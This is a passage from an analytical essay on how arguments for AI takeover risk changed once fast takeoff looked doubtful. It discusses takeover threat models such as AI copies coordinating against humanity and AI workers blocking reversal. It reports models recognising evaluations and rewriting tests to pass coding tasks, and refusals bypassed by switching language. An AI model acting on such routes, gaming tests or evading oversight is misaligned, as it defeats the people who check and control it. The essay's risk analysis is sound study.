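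In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he explained why a mistake made gradually might be permanent. Suppose people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the decision. People could reach this point without any sudden step.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dropped superintelligence from the argument as well. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they might win even if none were cleverer than a person. There would be no takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because nothing would have passed human level. Chan and colleagues' estimate that one company's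 chips might match the daily work of 20 million researchers makes numbers on this scale more plausible. However, Karnofsky's argument still relies on a huge population of AIs appearing suddenly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route by which people could lose power without any AI plotting against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more and more of these roles, institutions lose that reason to care what people want. Any country or company that holds back from using AI falls behind its competitors. This route is the furthest from the early argument, since it would work even if AIs obeyed their owners.

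These accounts show that catastrophe is possible without a fast takeoff, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is. Over decades, people would have many chances to step in, and each account depends on their missing nearly all of these chances. Societies have fixed some slow problems they noticed, such as leaded petrol, and done too little about others.

The outcomes also differ. The early argument predicted a single system that nobody could stop, and often human extinction. In some versions of gradual disempowerment, people remain alive and well fed but have no say in anything. A reader who counts only extinction as a catastrophe should therefore give these routes less weight in b than a reader who counts any permanent loss of control. Under either definition, the calculation makes sense only if a and b refer to the same kind of outcome.

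### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called this his most important sentence: there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

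Christiano has also estimated the risk of AI takeover. He puts it at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

Paul Christiano, the best-known gradualist, is now among the most worried people in the field, but he no longer seems to be picturing a slow transition, so his worry is not proof that the risk survives without a fast takeoff. In an interview that Patel (2026) introduces in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also talks about how developers will train AIs "during the intelligence explosion". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident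 is most likely reason you will die*, quotes his statement on joining the board, which also tied the danger to a "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

If superintelligence arrived within a year, the takeoff would probably count as fast even by Christiano's output test. His warning therefore seems to reflect a higher f at least as much as a high b.

The two one-year figures allow a rough check. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence of the kind he describes, then 10% divided by one in three gives about a 30% chance of takeover once such a system exists. That is high, but it leaves a better than even chance that people would keep control, at least at first. (The division is crude, because the two figures may rest on different assumptions about what companies do.)

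His view should still worry anyone who took "continuous" to mean that there would be plenty of time.

### Fair revision or rescue?

People should change their arguments when a premise starts to look doubtful, but dropping the premise while leaving the conclusion unchanged is more suspicious.

In *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski described the change as it was happening. *Superintelligence* combined the alignment problem with a sudden jump in capabilities and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Later writers, including Christiano, kept the alignment problem but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. Others relied on neither and worried instead about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Adamczewski complained that outsiders often couldn't tell which argument motivated the people working on AI risk.

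Garfinkel was also uneasy that the classic arguments had influenced how many people used their careers and money, yet had received surprisingly little detailed criticism by 2020. He separated the claim of a sudden arrival from the claim of an explosive aftermath, which made it easier to see what would be left of the argument if one of them failed.

The main texts from before 2015 don't seem to claim that only a fast takeoff could cause a catastrophe. This bears on whether the revision was fair, because if they had claimed it, later writers could not simply have dropped fast takeoff and kept the rest of the argument. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had already allowed for a two-year foom and for many AIs instead of one. Bostrom spent a chapter of *Superintelligence* on worlds with many competing superintelligences, and warned that such a world might be extremely wealthy but have no conscious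 beings left to benefit.

But neither writer made these alternatives central. When Bostrom argues that doom is a plausible default, he begins with a first superintelligence that gains a decisive advantage. MIRI included the intelligence explosion in its list of five theses in 2013. Even Harms, who was sympathetic, needed a book published in 2025 to see that the argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion. Readers who thought fast takeoff was essential were wrong about what the texts literally said, but their mistake was reasonable.

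The formula can show when someone has kept their total risk estimate by raising b to make up for a lower f. Someone who starts with f = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 has a total of 0.34. If f falls to 0.2 and they still say 0.34 without changing a, they must have raised b to 0.3. They have tripled their estimate of the risk from a gradual takeoff and should explain why. Someone who starts with the same f and a but with b = 0.4 has a total of 0.46. After the same fall in f, they can keep that total by raising b to only 0.45, which needs little justification.

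Christiano passes this test fairly easily. He argued for gradual progress from the start, so he had no fast-takeoff argument to rescue, and in 2019 he said that a slower takeoff would reduce the danger. Much of the shift happened because people like him joined the field with different views, rather than because the same people changed their argument.

Yudkowsky is a harder case, because his confidence in doom is at least as high as it was in 2008, although AI has developed very differently from what he expected. In her review, Collier complains at length that he predicted alien values when he thought programmers would write AIs by hand, and predicts them again now that companies grow AIs from human writing. Harms replies that she has misdescribed the old argument, which was that nobody knew how to specify the right values by any method. If Harms is right, the conclusion never depended on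 how people built AI. That would clear Yudkowsky of switching arguments, but it would also mean he should have learned less from the details of language models than the book's discussion of them suggests.

Some evidence since 2014 supports raising b. Bostrom could only imagine an AI that behaved well because it was being watched, but researchers have since seen models recognise when they are being tested. Models have also cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests they were supposed to pass. Other evidence counts against raising b. Collier points out that overt hostility like that of the early Bing chatbot has become extremely rare, and that when chatbots flatter users into dependency, the cause is an ordinary commercial motive.

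A revised argument is also more respectable if it can be tested in new ways. Yudkowsky's is only partly testable. He expects safeguards developed on weaker AIs to fail on stronger ones, and the book gives an example. In 2022, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 people could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Researchers could test his prediction by taking the safeguards that work on one generation of models and applying them, unchanged, to later generations. If the safeguards kept working for five generations, his view should lose some support. He could still say that the step to an AI able to win is different from all the earlier steps, and no safe experiment could disprove that.

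In his 2019 account, Christiano predicts that some automated systems will fail badly before the catastrophe he describes, for instance an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he also says that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one first. A decade without medium-sized failures would therefore fit both his account and a world in which everything was fine.

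The claim that people will lose the ability to reverse course is easier to check. Once a year, a sample of hospitals, banks and government departments could try to run for a week without AI. If the share that succeed stays high while AI takes on more of the work, that would cast serious doubt on the accounts of gradual disempowerment. If the share falls steadily towards zero, people would learn something important about b without waiting for a takeoff, fast or slow.
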